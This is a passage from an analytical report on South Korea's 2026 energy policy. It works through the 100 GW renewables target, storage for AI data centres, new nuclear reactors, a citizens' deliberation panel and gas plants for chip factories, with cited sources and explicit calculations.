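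Each year of slow growth raises the pace needed to reach the target. Total renewable capacity was still below 40 GW on 1 October 2026, according to a report on the ministry's anniversary press conference (이, 2026, *출범 1년 기후부, 재생에너지 가속 페달…김성환 장관 “내년 10GW 이상 확대”*). If capacity reaches 40 GW by the end of the year, South Korea will have to add 60 GW in four years, or 15 GW a year. Finishing a year early would require 20 GW a year.

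Kim told the press conference that South Korea could add at least 10 GW of solar a year from 2027, with wind gradually picking up. That would be about three times the recent pace for all renewables together, and still not enough:

40 GW at the end of 2026 + 4 × 10 GW of solar + 6.7 GW of wind ≈ 87 GW

The wind figure assumes that the committee's outlook for 2030 is correct. Reaching 100 GW would require solar additions to average more than 13 GW a year from 2027. Kim said "at least" 10 GW a year, which is consistent with the target, but adding only 10 GW a year would miss it by about 13 GW.

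Earlier governments missed easier targets. Under a previous plan, renewables were to supply 11.4% of electricity in 2024 but supplied 9.1%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Declares Major Shift to Renewable Energy, but Practical Limitations Remain Evident*.

### Where the panels would go

In the May plan, the ministry identified two main groups of sites. The first is ten solar complexes of about a gigawatt each, 12 GW in total, mostly around Seoul and in the neighbouring Chungcheong and Gangwon regions. The sites include reclaimed land at Sihwa, Hwaong, Taean and Seosan, lakes suitable for floating panels, the grounds of closed coal plants, and a "Peace Solar Belt" near the border with North Korea. These areas are closer to the capital's factories than Honam is, and the government says they have more spare grid capacity.

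Large reclaimed sites also let a ministry negotiate one project instead of hundreds, though that project can still need several ministries to agree. On 28 August 이데일리 reported that the government would work out support for the Sihwa and Hwaong projects with the other ministries involved.

The second group is much larger. The ministry wants 44.2 GW on land and structures that people already use for something else:

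- roofs of factories and industrial estates
- farmland with crops under raised panels, and reservoirs with floating ones
- roads, railways and irrigation channels
- schools, car parks and similar places

It also wants to put small balcony panels on two million apartments. The National Assembly made the farmland part easier on 7 May, when it passed a separate law for solar panels above crops. According to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), the bill treats certain permits to convert farmland as granted once a project is approved.

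The two groups add up to 56.2 GW, almost exactly the 55.7 GW of commercial solar that South Korea has to add by 2030. Some lakes may be counted in both groups, which would make the total lower. Either way, the list leaves almost no reserve for projects that fail or open late. Small and medium-sized projects make up nearly four-fifths of the list, so thousands of factory owners, farmers, schools and local authorities would have to agree to host them within about four years.

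### How close a solar farm may be to a house

Many local governments ban solar farms within a certain distance of homes and roads. These setback rules protect neighbours from glare and changes to their view, but in a densely populated country they exclude a lot of usable land. Around a single house, a 100-metre setback excludes about 3 hectares, and a 200-metre setback about 13. In a village, doubling the setback increases the excluded area by a smaller proportion, because the circles around the houses overlap.

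In 2017 and again in 2023, the ministry then responsible for energy recommended that local governments require setbacks of at most 100 metres from homes and none from roads. The recommendations weren't binding. In March 2026, the National Assembly revised the law to ban setbacks in principle, but the government can define exceptions by decree.

The climate ministry published its draft decree on the same day as the May plan, with exceptions that set distances of 200 metres from homes and 100 metres from roads. Kwon objected that a ministry created to speed up renewable energy was proposing stricter distances than its predecessor, and that the exceptions had become the general rule. The road limit was especially odd because the ministry had just named roads as one of the main sites for solar panels.

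By late August the ministry had agreed to drop the required distance between solar farms and roads. The revised rule, which was due to take effect in September, still caps the required distance from homes at 200 metres. It should open more land to solar farms than the May draft, though the committee won't recalculate the country's solar potential until the 13th Basic Plan. Villagers may still oppose solar farms that comply with the rule, so the ministry is counting on payments to residents to gain their support. One of its schemes, the "Sunlight Income Village", shares revenue from panels with the people who live near them.

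### Fixed prices for new projects

The South Korean government estimates that solar power in the country costs 2.2 times the world average, and onshore wind power 3.2 times. Permits, payments to win local consent and the high price of renewable energy certificates all add to the cost, according to The Asia Business Daily.

The certificates are part of the Renewable Portfolio Standard, the quota system that has supported renewables until now. It requires large generating companies to cover a share of their output with renewable power, either by building plants or by buying certificates from other owners. A solar farm therefore earns the wholesale price of its electricity plus the price of its certificates, and both change over time.

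The ministry plans to replace the current certificate system with long-term contracts at a fixed price. Developers would bid the price they need, and the cheapest bids for each technology would win. According to Shin & Kim's Korean-language summary, the spot market for certificates would close after a grace period of two to three years. Large generating companies would have to add a set amount of renewable capacity instead of covering a share of their output with certificates, and only plants they build alone or with partners would count. The change needs new legislation, including rules to protect owners who invested under the old system.

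A fixed price makes a project cheaper mainly by making its income more predictable, so banks lend at lower rates. For example, a solar farm that costs 1.3 million won per kilowatt to build and runs at a capacity factor of 15% needs about 93 won per kilowatt-hour to repay that cost over 20 years at 7% interest, but about 73 won at 4%. Land rent and maintenance add to both figures.

The ministry wants solar contract prices to fall from about 150 won per kilowatt-hour to less than 80 won by 2035, and offshore wind prices from 330 won to less than 150. Cheaper loans would help, but they couldn't bring either price down that far alone. At the National Assembly's audit on 7 October, the lawmaker Lee Yong-woo called for lower costs at every stage, from installation and permits to grid connection. Kim replied that a committee on solar competitiveness would work on prices and training more workers,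 according to 김 (2026), in *[국감] 기후에너지환경부 “재생에너지 100GW, 관건은 가격”…태양광 발전사업 비용 낮춘다*.

The Asia Business Daily's *[Reporter's Notebook] What Matters More Than the 100GW Renewable Energy Blueprint* doubts that fixed-price contracts alone would change much in the short term. It also points to a conflict between the government's industrial policy of using more Korean panels and its goal of much cheaper electricity. Korean-made panels fell from 72.5% of the domestic market in 2018 to 41.6% in 2025 as cheaper Chinese ones replaced them. Until Korean factories can match Chinese prices, the government will have to favour one aim over the other.

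### Offshore wind would come mostly after 2030

The committee expects onshore and offshore wind to contribute only 9.2 GW to the 2030 target, but total wind capacity to reach 60.5 GW by 2040, three-quarters of it offshore. Wind turbines can produce power at night and in winter, when solar panels produce little or nothing.

Until now, offshore wind developers generally had to choose their own sites, negotiate with fishing communities and collect permits from many agencies. One refusal could end a project after years of work. A special law on offshore wind that took effect in March 2026 lets the government choose development zones in advance. The ministry is also preparing an auction schedule up to 2035. Developers should face fewer surprises, although fishing communities may still object to the zones the government chooses.

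Ports and ships also limit how fast South Korea can build offshore wind farms. According to Shin & Kim, the country has only two regional support ports for offshore wind, and the ministry wants enough new ones by 2030 to handle equipment for 4 GW a year. That would be slightly too little for the committee's outlook, in which capacity grows from 3.1 GW in 2030 to 25 GW in 2035, or almost 4.4 GW a year. The ministry also wants to have two ships before 2030 that can install 15-megawatt turbines, and at least six in total after that. Several wind farms could share a substation on an island or the coast, which would reduce the cost of connecting each one, but as of June the ministry had not published a detailed plan for these "energy hubs".

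On land, the ministry would let developers use the weather service's wind data instead of putting up their own measuring masts. It wants to cut the preparation time for a wind farm to six years or less. A project that starts in 2027 and takes the full six years would be ready for construction in 2033, which is why the ministry is relying on solar power to meet the 2030 target.

### How much electricity 100 GW would produce

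The Korea Energy Economics Institute's estimate of 150 TWh a year, which 류 reported from the August forum, assumes 80 GW of solar and 20 GW of wind. Its overall capacity factor of 17% is consistent with about 15% for solar and 25% for wind. Slides from the Korean Nuclear Society use 17% for solar, 25% for onshore wind and 45% for offshore wind. The committee's 2030 mix has more solar and less wind than the institute's, which would lower output by nearly 10 TWh a year, though existing hydropower and biomass plants would make up for at least some of that.

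The institute compared the 150 TWh with the 260 TWh that the mega-projects may use, and concluded that 100 GW isn't enough. The real gap is wider, because South Korea already uses part of the 150 TWh. Renewables supplied about a tenth of the 596 TWh generated in 2025, or roughly 60 TWh, and homes, offices and existing factories will still need that electricity in 2030. The new plants would add only about 90 TWh, a little over a third of what the mega-projects may need.

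However, the comparison mixes different years. The 100 GW is due in 2030, while the 260 TWh is based on data centres being finished by 2035 and chip factories by 2041. A fairer comparison uses the committee's outlook for 2040. At capacity factors of 15% for solar, 25% for onshore wind and 45% for offshore wind, the plants in that outlook would produce about 415 TWh. This is around 355 TWh more than renewables produce today, an increase well above 260 TWh.

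But the government has also promised to close its coal plants by 2040. Coal supplied 29% of electricity in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Argus, which is about 173 TWh a year. Replacing coal and supplying the mega-projects would take about 433 TWh, not counting electric cars and heat pumps. Renewables would fall short by nearly 80 TWh even if developers built all 220 GW on time. If offshore turbines reached a capacity factor of only 35%, the shortfall would grow by 40 TWh. The government wants nuclear power to fill much of this gap.

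### Too much power at noon

The 2030 target is for capacity, and more capacity doesn't always mean more usable electricity. By then South Korea would have about 95 GW of solar panels, including those for owners' own use. On a clear spring day they might reach three-quarters of their rated output, or 71 GW. South Korean power stations produced an average of 68 GW in 2025. Demand will be higher in 2030, but on a mild Sunday it could still be lower than solar output alone, while nuclear reactors that are slow to adjust keep running.

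The grid operator then has to switch off some of the panels, which is known as curtailment. Storage reduces the need for it. 황 (2026), in *[이슈]재생에너지 100GW, 발전소 지은 뒤 전기 공급 여부가 관건*, argues that the target's success will probably depend on how much the new plants generate and how much of their output the operator has to curtail.

The ministry is expanding "flexible connections", which let developers join a crowded part of the grid without waiting for a new line if they accept curtailment when the grid can't take the power. This adds capacity quickly and may well be worthwhile, since a panel that is off for a few hours in spring is still useful for the rest of the year. But it could also mean that South Korea reaches 100 GW while generating noticeably less than 150 TWh.

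### A data centre on solar power alone

Take a data centre that draws a constant 1 GW, or 24 GWh a day. At a capacity factor of 15%, each gigawatt of solar panels produces 3.6 GWh on an average day, so the data centre would need:

24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 GW of panels

Suppose the panels can supply the full 1 GW for ten hours a day. The data centre uses 10 GWh directly and needs 14 GWh from batteries for the other fourteen hours. If the batteries lose a tenth of the energy, the panels have to produce 15.6 GWh to deliver 14 GWh. Daily production therefore has to rise to 25.6 GWh, which takes about 7.1 GW of panels.

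Now suppose a cloudy winter week in which the panels produce 40% of their average, or 10.2 GWh a day. The data centre uses nearly all of this directly, so little is left for the night. It is short of 13.8 GWh every day:

7 × 13.8 ≈ 97 GWh over the week

Its owner would need about seven times as much storage for the cloudy week as for an ordinary night. Alternatively, the owner could build almost 18 GW of panels, enough for the cloudy week, and waste most of their output on sunny days.

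At an assumed 200,000 won per kilowatt-hour, a 14 GWh overnight battery would cost 2.8 trillion won. The companies estimate that 8.4 GW of data centres will cost 550 trillion won, or about 65 trillion won per gigawatt, so the battery would add about 4% to the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Storage for the cloudy week would cost about 19 trillion won, or 30% of the price of the data centre, and the owner would use most of it only a few times a year.

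Batteries can therefore supply solar power overnight at a price that a data-centre company could afford. They are poorly suited to covering a week of bad weather, for which the country needs wind, nuclear reactors or plants that can burn stored fuel.

If all the announced data centres opened, they would draw 13.8 GW on average. Supplying them with solar power alone would take about 98 GW of panels, more solar capacity than South Korea plans to have for all purposes in 2030, and about 190 GWh of storage to cover each night. No Korean data centre has to rely on solar and storage alone, because the grid pools many sources and many users.

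### The storage that South Korea has and plans

Existing storage is much smaller. South Korea's pumped-storage stations can deliver about 4.7 GW. If they can run for six to eight hours on full reservoirs, they hold about 28 to 38 GWh, and the grid already uses them to balance existing plants. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power is developing another 1.8 GW at Yeongdong, Hongcheon and Pocheon, but it planned to open those stations between 2030 and 2034. Pumped hydro will therefore add little before the solar target is due.

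Batteries are faster. In 2025 the government held its first large auction for grid batteries, for 540 MW that can run for six hours, or 3.24 GWh. That is less than a quarter of what the 1 GW data centre in the example needs for one night. South Korea would need dozens of auctions of that size to run its announced data centres on solar power.

The August plan includes more batteries and pumped hydro, but Jung's report on it gives no quantities. In May the ministry proposed batteries on local distribution grids so that more solar farms could connect there. K-GX adds a pilot production line at Ochang for storage systems with sodium batteries, which don't use lithium. A pilot line helps develop an industry but won't provide much storage by 2030. The Green Transition Research Institute, a private climate policy group, criticised the May plan for lacking a detailed strategy on batteries and pumped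 storage, and the plans published by October still lacked one.

Fixed-price contracts may discourage storage. If a solar farm earns the same 80 won for every kilowatt-hour at noon and at night, its owner has no reason to buy a battery. Under the old system, the owner had at least a weak reason, because the wholesale price could change during the day. The ministry is considering whether to let combined solar and battery projects bid for long-term contracts. Such contracts would work best if they paid more for power after sunset.

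Choi In-seon, a director at the energy company H Energy, said in August that targets for renewables should come with market conditions that let companies invest in batteries and in demand response, meaning payments to customers who cut their consumption when power is scarce. 정 (2026), in *이재명정부의 전기본…'졸속'에 '속도전' '일방적 자료'*, reported the remark along with similar criticism of the 12th Basic Plan.

### How far data centres can shift their load

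A data centre could also use less electricity at night, though its flexibility depends on what it does. A company training an AI model can save its progress, slow down and continue later. A chatbot's users can't wait until morning for answers, but the company may be able to send some requests to a data centre elsewhere. Chip factories are much less flexible, because an interruption can ruin the wafers in production.

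In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the American company Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours without unacceptable delays to the work. If a 1 GW data centre did the same, it would save 0.75 GWh, about 5% of the 14 GWh it needs from storage each night. So this kind of flexibility does little to move consumption from night to day.

Cutting data centres' power use could be much more useful during the few hours a year when demand is highest. The planners expect data centres to add 11.9 GW to the national peak in 2040. A 25% cut would reduce that by about 3 GW, as much as two large reactors produce. However, the planners' peak forecast already seems to subtract large savings from efficiency and demand response, so the government can't count the same cuts again when it decides how many plants to build.

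Longer reductions are possible but expensive. At 65 trillion won per gigawatt, a one-gigawatt data centre that lasts ten years costs about 740 million won per hour, before interest. In that hour it uses a million kilowatt-hours of electricity, which cost 180 million won at an assumed price of 180 won each. Shutting it down for an hour therefore saves only about a quarter of what the idle equipment costs. The AI chips are likely to become outdated in less than ten years, which makes idle time even more expensive. Data-centre owners would therefore usually rather pay for a battery than shut down at night.

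## New nuclear reactors and the citizens' panel

In the August plan, the ministry commits to keeping existing reactors as a steady source of power, but not to building more. The 12th Basic Plan is supposed to settle whether South Korea adds large reactors or small modular reactors (SMRs), which produce up to about 0.3 GW each and which companies hope to build largely in factories. The ministry has promised to hear from a panel of 300 citizens first.

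A year earlier, in September 2025, President Lee had seemed to rule out new reactors. He said at a press conference that a reactor takes at least 15 years to build, that only one site was available and that SMR technology wasn't ready. *李 "원전 짓는데 15년, 현실성 없어"…신규 건설 사실상 중단* (조 and 전, 2025) treated this as the end of the reactors in the 11th plan. But World Nuclear News reported that in a poll commissioned by the ministry in January 2026, more than 80% of respondents considered nuclear power necessary and more than 60% supported the planned reactors. Kim Sung-hwan then confirmed the plan's two large reactors and said that the ministry was "not deliberately closing off" more, according to The Asia Business Daily.

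The mega-projects turned that remark into a formal review. On 13 July Kim told the president that the ministry would decide on additional reactors and SMRs after consulting experts and the public, according to 뉴스토마토's *신규 원전·SMR 검토 공식화…"2040년까지 50GW 필요* (2026). The demand forecast had changed a great deal since Lee's press conference, but reactors still took just as long to build.

### Existing and planned reactors

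South Korea has 26 reactors in operation, and the government has already decided on the following additions.

| Reactors | Capacity | Stage | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeul 3 and 4, Ulsan | 2.8 GW | Under construction | First half of 2027 and of 2028 |
| Shin-Hanul 3 and 4, Uljin | 2.8 GW | Construction of unit 3 began in May 2025 | 2032 and 2033 |
| First SMR plant, Gijang (Busan) | 0.7 GW | In the 11th plan; detailed design starts in 2027 | 2035 |
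| Two large reactors, Yeongdeok | 2.8 GW | In the 11th plan; construction permit due in the early 2030s | 2037 to 2038 |

In January the last two reactors still had no site. Asia Business Daily's *Power Operations Must Focus on Renewables and Nuclear Power* reported that the government expected to choose one within the year. The site is now Yeongdeok, on the east coast, where an earlier government abandoned a nuclear project. It was therefore presumably the one site Lee had in mind.

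The six large reactors and the SMR plant would produce about 68 TWh a year if they ran at 85% of capacity. In the 11th plan, the government expected nuclear output to grow by the same amount, from 180.5 TWh in 2023 to 248.3 TWh in 2038. Output can reach that level only if the old reactors keep running too.

Eleven of South Korea's reactors were due to close under the 9th plan when they reached the end of their design lives, ten in the 2020s and one in 2034. The design life is 30 years for the three heavy-water reactors at Wolsong and 40 years for the other eight. Yoon Suk-yeol's government dropped those closures from the 10th plan in January 2023, according to a 2024 paper by Lee Heon-seok of Energy Justice Actions, a group that opposes nuclear power. The eleven reactors have a combined capacity of about 9.5 GW and can produce about 70 TWh a year, nearly as much as seven new large reactors.

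Each of the eleven reactors needs the nuclear regulator's approval to keep operating after its licence expires. An extension lasts ten years from the day the old licence ran out, so a slow review uses up part of it. Kori 2's licence expired in April 2023, but the regulator didn't approve its extension until November 2025. The reactor can run until 2033, having lost more than two and a half of its ten extra years. Even if the regulator extends every licence once, ten of the eleven reactors will need a second extension to operate through 2040. These reviews matter more for the electricity supply of the 2030s than the decision on new reactors.

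### How long a large reactor takes

The government's 11th plan allowed 13 years and 11 months for a new large reactor. On that schedule, a reactor that enters the process in January 2027 would be ready in December 2040, the last month of the 12th plan. None of the last six reactors of the type South Korea intends to build has been that fast. 한겨레21's *원전 공론화 파행* (2026) compares their planned and actual dates.

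| Reactor | Entered a Basic Plan | Planned completion | Actual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeul 1 | August 2002 | September 2010 | December 2016 |
| Saeul 2 | August 2002 | September 2011 | August 2019 |
| Shin-Hanul 1 | December 2006 | December 2015 | December 2022 |
| Shin-Hanul 2 | December 2006 | December 2016 | April 2024 |
| Saeul 3 | December 2008 | December 2018 | First half of 2027 (target) |
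| Saeul 4 | December 2008 | December 2019 | First half of 2028 (target) |

The average so far is 16 years and 9 months, and it's still rising because two of the six reactors aren't finished. At that pace, a reactor that starts in January 2027 would deliver power in October 2043. By one account, four of the six date back to earlier Basic Plans, which would make the average about two years longer.

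조 and 전 objected to Lee's figure of 15 years, saying a reactor takes five to seven years to build. The two figures probably have different starting points. Construction can take five to seven years when all goes well, but an AI company that needs the electricity also has to wait for the site selection, environmental review and permit that come first.

A new project might avoid some of the causes of these delays. A supplier forged test certificates for cables at Saeul 1 and 2, and the operator had to replace the cables. After an earthquake near Gyeongju in 2016, the regulator tightened its seismic standards while other reactors were in progress. A shorter legal working week slowed Saeul 3 and 4 further. Still, all six reactors ran into some problem, and each of the four finished ones was delayed by more than six years.

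If the government shortened permits and construction to about ten years, it could schedule reactors for 2039 or 2040 in the 12th plan. They would still be too late for most of the mega-projects. The government wants all four Honam chip factories finished by June 2030, and SK plans to complete its data centres by 2035. Samsung's last factory at Yongin, due in 2040, is one of the few projects for which a reactor approved now might be ready in time.

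The only large reactors added before the mid-2030s will be the four at Saeul and Shin-Hanul. They would produce about 42 TWh a year, or 16% of what the mega-projects may use. The 11th plan, which predates the mega-projects, already included that electricity in the supply needed to meet other demand.

### SMRs and fusion

The first Korean SMR plant wouldn't be ready in time either. On 12 August, eight days after the briefing on the August plan, the ministry presented a research programme for SMRs, fusion and new kinds of renewable technology. According to 안 (2026), in *[7대 SEED 프로젝트]기후부, '미래 청정에너지' SEED로 탄소중립·AI 전력난 동시 타개*, the ministry wants the Korean design, i-SMR, to start commercial operation at Gijang in 2035. The i-SMR uses ordinary water as coolant, like South Korea's large reactors, and one plant combines several small reactors.

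Detailed design is to start in 2027. By 2030, the government wants to complete licensing rules that set safety goals instead of prescribing a particular technology. It also wants to let developers discuss a design with the regulator before they formally apply. That schedule leaves five years between the new rules and the first commercial power from a design nobody has built, which is less time than South Korea has needed for reactors it had built many times.

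Even if a 0.7 GW plant is finished on time, it would produce about 5 TWh a year, or 2% of what the mega-projects may need. Small modular reactors (SMRs) would show their advantage later, if factories can make many identical units and each becomes cheaper and quicker to install. The government and companies would jointly fund a special company to run research on designs that don't use water as a coolant. The ministry also hopes to use SMRs to supply heat to industrial estates and power ships.

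Fusion is further off. Fusion reactors release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, while today's nuclear plants split heavy ones. The ministry wants to demonstrate 100 megawatts of electric power from fusion in the 2030s, but SK's first phase of data centres would need fifty times as much. The ministry also plans an AI simulation of a reactor to speed up work on controlling the plasma, the extremely hot gas in which fusion happens. Even if the demonstration works, planners can't count on fusion electricity before 2040.

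### The case for more reactors

Supporters mostly base their case on the fact that data centres run day and night. Lee Ki-bok, then president of the Korean Nuclear Society, said in 이데일리's *AI 뒷받침할 에너지원은 원전뿐* (2025) that an AI data centre needs at least ten times as much power as a conventional one, around the clock, and that nuclear power is currently the only way to supply it without carbon emissions. Nuclear is not the only way, because batteries can store enough solar power for an ordinary night, but they are poorly suited to covering a cloudy winter week, when a reactor keeps running. But reactors stop for refuelling and repairs, so a data centre that relied on a single one would need backup for weeks at a time.

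Another argument for new reactors, made in the 세계일보 editorial *메가 프로젝트로 전력 수요 급증, 원전 신설 필요* (2026), is that the extra demand equals the capacity of 19 large ones. The comparison is a fair measure of the demand, but it makes little sense as a building plan because nobody could finish 19 additional reactors by 2040.

If South Korea closed its coal plants and supplied every mega-project, the planned renewables would leave a shortfall of nearly 80 TWh a year in 2040. The reactors already decided on would cover about 68 TWh of that, and one more large reactor could fill the remaining gap. If the eleven old reactors closed, the gap would grow by 70 TWh, and South Korea would need nearly eight more. Missing the offshore wind targets would widen the gap further, while cancelled data centres would shrink it. The case for new reactors is therefore strongest as insurance against old ones closing or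 wind farms coming late, although new reactors wouldn't start to help until the 2040s.

According to 류, Park Woo-young of the Korea Energy Economics Institute argued at the August forum that the plants that take longest to build need the earliest decisions, and that waiting would leave fewer carbon-free sources to choose from after 2035. Yet the institute's timetable schedules licence extensions for old reactors before 2030 and the decision on additional reactors and SMRs between 2030 and 2035. By then the government would know how many data centres the companies had built. If it decided in 2030, the new plants would start supplying power in the mid-2040s.

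### The case against

Lee objected in 2025 that reactors are slow to build, and their cost also depends heavily on construction time. The official budget for Shin-Hanul 3 and 4 is about 11.7 trillion won, or 4.2 trillion won per gigawatt. Repaying that over 40 years at 7% interest takes about 42 won per kilowatt-hour if the reactors run at 85% of capacity, less than half the 93 won for a solar farm at the same interest rate. The reactor figure excludes fuel, staff, waste and the interest that builds up during construction.

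Delays can raise the cost considerably. If a company has spent half its budget when a seven-year delay begins, 7% interest on that half adds about 30% to the total cost. Supporters reply that South Korea can avoid such delays by building the same design repeatedly with experienced suppliers. The last six reactors, all of one design, provide little evidence for this so far.

Reactors also combine badly with large amounts of solar power, because each additional one that keeps running on a clear spring day adds 1.4 GW to the midday surplus. The ministry's answer is "flexible operation", which means turning reactors down at midday and back up in the evening, as French operators have done for decades. Asia Business Daily's *Solar-Nuclear Energy Mix?* reports that Joo Han-kyu, president of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, told a January forum that gas plants had previously adjusted their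 output to match demand. It also reports that price was the real issue in the discussion.

Running a reactor below full power raises the price of its electricity, because most of the cost is in construction and turning it down saves very little. If flexible operation reduced a reactor's capacity factor from 85% to 65%, the 42 won would rise to about 55. Nuclear power and storage can complement each other, because batteries that store the midday surplus would let reactors run steadily.

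South Korea also has no permanent store for spent nuclear fuel, which remains highly radioactive for many thousands of years and is now kept at the power stations. A 2025 law sets targets of 2050 for an interim store and 2060 for a permanent one. Supporters of new reactors point out that the volume is small and that the country needs a store anyway for its existing waste. But more reactors would require a larger store, and towns may be even less willing to host one that keeps growing.

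The same problem affects reactor sites. The two reactors in the 11th plan already take up the Yeongdeok site, so any more would need room there, at an existing nuclear plant, or in a town that has never had one. Building at existing plants would be politically easier but would concentrate even more generation on a few stretches of coast far from Seoul and Honam.

### What the ministry is asking the citizens

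In September 2026 the government announced a three-month public deliberation on the role of nuclear power. According to 서울신문, the ministry launched the committee in charge on 2 October and plans to use the results as a reference for the 12th plan, so they won't bind the government. The committee also collects opinions online, but its main event is a debate among the 300 citizens from 11 to 13 December.

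Nine experts advise the panel. Three favour expanding nuclear power, three favour reducing it and three are neutral. The commissioners who run the process are meant to be neutral. 한겨레21 doesn't explain how the committee selected the citizens. In 2017, when Moon Jae-in's government asked whether to finish the reactors now called Saeul 3 and 4, it used a stratified random sample of 471 people, according to Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation. In such a sample, organisers divide the population into groups, for example by age and region, and draw people at random from each. Nearly 60% of that panel favoured finishing the reactors, and the government accepted the result.

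The 2017 question had two possible answers. In October, the committee decided that this time it would ask people for the lowest and highest share of electricity that nuclear power should supply, 세계일보 reported. A range lets people express more than support or opposition, but how much nuclear power a given share represents depends on a demand forecast that the ministry may still change.

For example, suppose the citizens want nuclear power to keep the 35.2% share that the 11th plan foresees for 2038. In the committee's August base forecast, South Korea consumes 847.3 TWh in 2040. Ignoring losses in the grid, nuclear plants would have to supply:

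0.352 × 847.3 ≈ 298 TWh

That is 50 TWh more than the 11th plan expects from them, or the output of about five additional large reactors. If the ministry removed the data-centre demand planners added in August, forecast consumption would fall by about 56 TWh, and the same answer would require only three additional reactors. The reactors already planned would supply about 29% of electricity in the August forecast. Any minimum clearly above that would require additional reactors that South Korea almost certainly can't finish by 2040.

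### The boycott over 2050

The three experts who favour expansion are aware of this problem. On 23 November, two days before the first public debate, they suspended their participation, as 이데일리's *'원전 공론' 확대측 전문가 3인, 참여 중단 선언…25일 토론회 불참 예고* (2026) reported. The committee had decided to ask citizens for a percentage only for 2040, and the experts wanted one for 2050 too.

Jeong Beom-jin, a nuclear engineer at Kyung Hee University and one of the three, told 한겨레21 that the 11th plan already sets the supply until 2038, so a deliberation that stops at 2040 would decide only two years of supply. This argument is strong for reactors but much weaker for solar farms and batteries, which the new plan can still add long before 2038.

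The experts who favour reduction replied that no official forecast of electricity demand in 2050 exists, so citizens would have no basis for choosing a percentage. Jeong accepted this objection as fair but blamed the committee, which had originally asked the experts to write down shares for both years. The committee then proposed asking only whether nuclear power should shrink, stay the same or grow by 2050. The reduction side also rejected this, arguing that the government in ten years' time should decide it in the 17th Basic Plan. But if a reactor takes 17 years, the government has to decide in the early 2030s whether it wants one running in 2050. It doesn't need to know the exact share today, and asking about the general direction seems a reasonable compromise.

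Because of the boycott, the debate on 25 November became a briefing at which the neutral experts explained both sides' arguments. According to 세계일보, they couldn't give clear answers to citizens' questions. 옥 (2026) reported in *찬반 갈등에 흔들리는 원전 공론화* that the event began at 8:30 in the morning, many of the 100 seats stayed empty and only about 100 people watched online. Choi Kyung-sook of the Korea Federation for Environmental Movements said the briefing offered little beyond what newspapers had already published.

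The committee says the boycott doesn't damage the process, because the experts only supply arguments and don't run it. But the committee underestimates their role, since citizens learn a lot from hearing each side answer the other. In early December it was still unclear whether either side's experts would attend the main debate.

Environmental groups had distrusted the process from the start and refused to nominate experts, because they expected it to justify an expansion that the government had already chosen. 한겨레21's *2026 원전 공론화위, ‘답정너’를 거부한다* (2026) reports similar objections from about 30 experts, who say that the answer is already fixed. 세계일보 counts three earlier deliberations on nuclear issues and reports that a chair resigned and a committee was accused of exceeding its powers.

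### The delayed 12th Basic Plan

The deliberation has also delayed the national electricity plan. In July Kim expected to present a draft before the National Assembly's autumn session, and in August the expected date was October. On 26 October Kim told the Assembly that the ministry would report the plan to lawmakers between late December and early January, because the deliberation would not end until early or mid-December (송). The ministry wants a final version by February 2027.

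The schedule leaves the government little time to use the citizens' answers. In August it promised to decide on new reactors before the end of the year, and the panel finishes on 13 December. If the government keeps that promise, it will have 18 days to analyse the results, choose a number of reactors and fit them into an overall plan.

The citizens are short of time too. The committee began sending them a 208-page booklet on demand forecasts and types of power plants only about two weeks before the debate. The 2017 panel had a month to study a single construction project. Kim announced a public consultation on reactors in July, so the ministry could have started well before October.

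Complaints about haste extend beyond nuclear power. In August a residents' group from Miryang and Cheongdo that opposes transmission towers called the public forums on the 12th plan hurried and deceptive, according to 정. In the same article, the Climate Media Hub, which works on climate communication, said the ministry had promised more transparency but had published neither the models nor the data behind its April forecast.

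In February, nuclear supporters had complained of the opposite bias. Asia Business Daily's *Electricity Plan Experts '6 From Civic Groups vs 1 From Nuclear'* reported criticism that the plan's expert committee had six members from civic groups and only one from the nuclear field. The ministry replied that it would disclose each stage of the work and collect opinions. Bias is hard to judge from outside, since each side claims the process favours the other. The ministry's own timetable supports the charge of haste, which is much easier to check.

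## Gas-fired plants for chip factories and data centres

At a press briefing the day before he presented the August plan to the president, Kim Sung-whan said the government could build a gas-fired power station in Honam if chipmaking there needs heat or steam, Newspim reported. Such a plant would be hard to reconcile with a carbon-free plan. Seoul Shinmun reported that the government would decide by the end of the year.

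A gas plant that supplies steam to a chip factory would probably burn more gas than one built only as a backup for electricity. A backup plant can stand idle until demand peaks or the wind drops, but a steam plant has to run whenever the factory needs heat, and chip factories operate continuously.

### Why chip factories need heat

Chip factories need heat to keep the temperature and humidity of their cleanrooms within narrow limits. Fans constantly bring in fresh air, which is cold and dry in winter, so the factory has to warm and moisten it, often with steam. Factories also heat the very pure water and the chemical baths that clean the silicon wafers. A data centre's servers, by contrast, produce more heat than anyone nearby can use. Kim's reason for a gas plant therefore applies only to the chip factories.

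A combined heat and power plant burns gas in a turbine that drives a generator, then uses the hot exhaust to boil water. The steam drives a second turbine, but the plant draws some of it off partway through and pipes it to the factory for heat. This slightly reduces the plant's electricity output but uses heat that an ordinary power station would release into the air or the sea.

Suppose such a plant burns 100 units of gas and delivers 50 units of electricity and 35 of heat. An ordinary gas power station with an efficiency of 58% and a gas boiler with an efficiency of 90% would need more fuel for the same result:

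50 ÷ 0.58 + 35 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 125 units of gas

The combined heat and power plant saves a fifth. That is a good reason to choose it over other ways of burning gas if someone can use the heat, but it doesn't show that the factory needs to burn gas.

### The emissions of a constant gigawatt

A site that draws a constant 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. A September study by the research firm PLANiT, commissioned by Greenpeace and Korea Beyond Fossil Fuels, a network of civic groups, includes a scenario in which every coal plant has closed, gas plants produce 224 TWh and the power sector emits about 90 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. Dividing those emissions by the gas output gives an emission factor for gas of 0.40 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

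For the 2025 grid, Argus puts coal at 29% and gas at 28% of generation in the first eleven months. If a coal plant emits 0.85 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a typical value, the average is:

0.29 × 0.85 + 0.28 × 0.40 ≈ 0.36 tonnes per megawatt-hour

| Supply for 1 GW all year | Tonnes of CO₂ per MWh | Million tonnes of CO₂ a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants | 0.40 | 3.5 |
| Average Korean grid, 2025 | 0.36 | 3.1 |
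| Nuclear, solar or wind | 0 at the plant | 0 |

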